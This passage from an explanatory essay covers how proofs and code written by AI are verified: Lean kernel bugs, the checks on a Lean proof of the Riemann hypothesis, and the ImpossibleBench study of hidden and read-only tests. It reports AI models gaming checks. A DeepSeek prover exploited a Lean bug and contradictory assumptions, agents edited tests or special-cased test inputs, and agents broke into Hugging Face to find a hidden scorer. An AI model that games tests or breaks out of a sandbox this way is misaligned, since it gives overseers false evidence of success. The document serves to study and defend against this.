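The results for the 13 extra problems were worse. According to the archived discussion, DeepSeek acknowledges in its revised paper that the smaller model used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems, but says the larger model's output showed no such behaviour. One user doubted the claim about the larger model, because a faulty proof had disappeared from the published solutions to another benchmark and the larger model's score there had dropped by one.

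The smaller model's proofs can still mislead evaluators who use an old version of Lean. Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, listed the axioms behind every proof that had compiled. With 32 attempts per problem, this check removed four of the model's PutnamBench successes when it wrote whole proofs directly, and 11 when a search program guided it. With 128 attempts, the check removed eight and 19, respectively. All of the removed proofs had also passed a scan for the word "sorry". Bodla and Yang don't attribute the higher counts to the search program.

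The model may have learned the trick in training, but this is less certain. A reward that depends only on passing the check would reinforce the trick, and Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, regard the case as an example of what such training produces. They recommend using the strictest available checks during training as well as in the final evaluation.

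### Errors in the kernel

The kernel is also software and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about number sequences, and Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug. De Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the Lean developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

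The false proof had also passed a separately written checker, nanoda, because of a second, unrelated bug. The nanoda developers had already fixed that bug, but the check used a week-old version. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, used the episode to question whether independent checkers are worthwhile. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past a kernel, and compared them to a spare car that breaks down along with the first. De Moura replied that the false proof had needed two different bugs in two programs. After the incident, an OpenAI researcher used a specialised AI to search Lean's kernel for more bugs. It found several, and nanoda caught all of them. This partly answers Paulson's objection, though the bugs were found by a deliberate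 search, not through false proofs that someone had already believed.

The Lean developers have since added checkers that come with a proof of their own reliability. One of them, con-leche, is proved never to accept a false theorem, provided standard set theory is consistent. A bug in the compiler that turns its code into a running program could still make it fail. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) therefore recommends using it alongside con-ron, a translation of con-leche into another programming language that relies on a different compiler.

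Breitner, who created con-leche, wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. DeepSeek's model did benefit from a Lean bug, but it wrote proofs in response to a prompt and may only have been repeating a pattern that had earned reward.

### Verifying the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

These precautions had their most prominent test on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. It consists of 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines of code. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, a theorem about packing spheres, took about 500,000 lines and 20 years of human work. Nobody could have read Alpöge's proof line by line in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*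 (2026) certified it as correct on 21 November.

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function ζ, whose zeros are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. In Mathlib it states that, for every complex number s,

if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The negative even numbers are zeros that mathematicians have always excluded. The condition s ≠ 1 is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, while Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

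*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis the year before, and experts in number theory and Lean had vetted the version in Mathlib. So the definition of success was fixed before the proof existed, and neither Alpöge nor Claude wrote it for this proof.

| Possible failure | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The statement isn't the Riemann hypothesis | Experts had reviewed Mathlib's definition | Correct |
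| The code doesn't compile | Dozens of people compiled it | No errors |
| The code proves something else | Two programs compared the theorem with a separate file containing only the statement | Exact match |
| The proof assumes something extra | Software listed the axioms behind the theorem | The three standard ones |
| The checker is faulty | Lean's kernel and several other checkers examined the exported proof | All accepted it |

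*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the status of each check on the first evening. One checker ran out of its allotted steps on five files and passed them after Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron gave no verdict because they didn't support one kind of definition in the proof. A newer version of con-leche accepted the proof in just over three minutes. Sutherland also compared 8,322 Mathlib files byte for byte with the official copies, which ruled out an altered library.

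Some of the checks involved Claude, which had found the proof. Claude wrote con-leche under Breitner's close supervision, and both Sutherland and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. But Lean's kernel and nanoda predate this work, and Lean's kernel had checked the proof of con-leche's reliability. Sutherland also published the exported proof with a digital fingerprint, so anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the test without Claude.

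In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports the same result from his own checks. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Six checkers accepted it, and its theorem statements were identical to the original's.

None of the checkers shows why the theorem is true. The Lean code settles the result, but Rubinstein's 265-page draft account for human readers still rests on 13 assumptions that it doesn't prove. If the goal had been a proof that mathematicians could follow, the checkers could not have tested whether Alpöge had met it.

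A written proof can also differ from the Lean proof that is meant to verify it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. An AI that translates a written argument into Lean gets credit once the code compiles, so it may replace a faulty step with a valid one. This proves the Lean theorem, but the written argument may still be wrong. The problem didn't arise with the Riemann hypothesis, because Alpöge released the proof in Lean from the start.

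### Hidden and read-only tests

Most programming tasks come with tests instead of a formal statement to prove. Agents edited such tests in several of the cases above. Making the test file read-only prevents that, and hiding it also keeps the agent from writing code just for the inputs the tests use.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini examined both restrictions in *ImpossibleBench* (2025). They took tasks from two collections, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. An agent that followed the instructions would fail the tests, so any pass meant it had cheated, and nobody had to judge its intentions. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on more than half of the altered SWE-bench tasks. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised the test inputs or changed how the program compared values.

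| Access to the tests | Effect on cheating | Effect on honest work |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Agents can edit the tests or write code to fit them | Agents can use failed tests to find their mistakes |
| Read-only | No edits, but agents can still write code to fit the tests | Agents can still learn from failed tests |
| Hidden | Close to zero | Agents solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks |

Stricter instructions also reduced cheating, as did letting the agent stop and report the contradiction. As in Palisade's tests with an unbeatable chess engine, the cheating rates are weak evidence of how agents behave on ordinary tasks.

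Hidden tests would also have helped in Vaid's experiments, because code written to satisfy the faulty visible test would have failed correct tests that the agents couldn't see. Hidden tests seem less useful for identifying cheats afterwards, and in *EvilGenie* they added very little.

Secrecy also gives agents something to look for, as it did for many of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, so hiding a scorer is only as effective as the sandbox around it.

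### Protected checks that measure the wrong thing

Tests cover only some of the inputs that a program may receive. Suppose a program gives the wrong answer for 1 percent of inputs, and a scorer runs it on 100 hidden inputs chosen at random. The chance that it passes every test is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

More than a third of such programs would get a perfect score without cheating. With 500 tests the figure falls below 1 percent, but only if the tests resemble the inputs the program will receive in use. A formal proof can cover every input, provided someone has correctly stated what the program should do.

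Even in mathematics, people often get the formal statement of a problem wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases they produced formal evidence of a defect, such as a counterexample or contradictory assumptions. Many of the versions are copies of one another, so these counts are not error rates.

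One problem's assumptions were that a sequence repeats every N places and that no smaller number has this property. But every sequence repeats after 0 places, since shifting it by nothing leaves it unchanged. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. A model could have "solved" the problem without any of the intended mathematics, and the kernel would have correctly accepted the answer. According to the Zulip Chat Archive, DeepSeek's revised paper describes its model exploiting contradictory assumptions in a problem from the same benchmark.

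Other errors make a problem unprovable, so a benchmark can understate a model's ability as well as overstate it. Locking the problem file doesn't help in either case. People have to read the statements to find these errors, and Lean's public leaderboard for AI provers now requires a review of each new problem before adding it. The leaderboard's software checks submitted solutions with comparator.

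Reviewing a statement is feasible when its terms already have precise definitions. Mathlib already had the definitions needed to state the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines, but a proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture needs over 10,000 lines of new code before anyone can attempt a proof. Most of what people ask of an agent is even further from a formal definition, and nobody has formally defined a helpful answer or a well-designed website.

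Making a program faster is an intermediate case. A proof could show that the new program gives the same results as the old one in fewer steps. But its running time on a real computer also depends on the processor, the memory and whatever else is running. A proof about running time in seconds would need axioms that describe all of these, and the kernel can't check whether those axioms are true.
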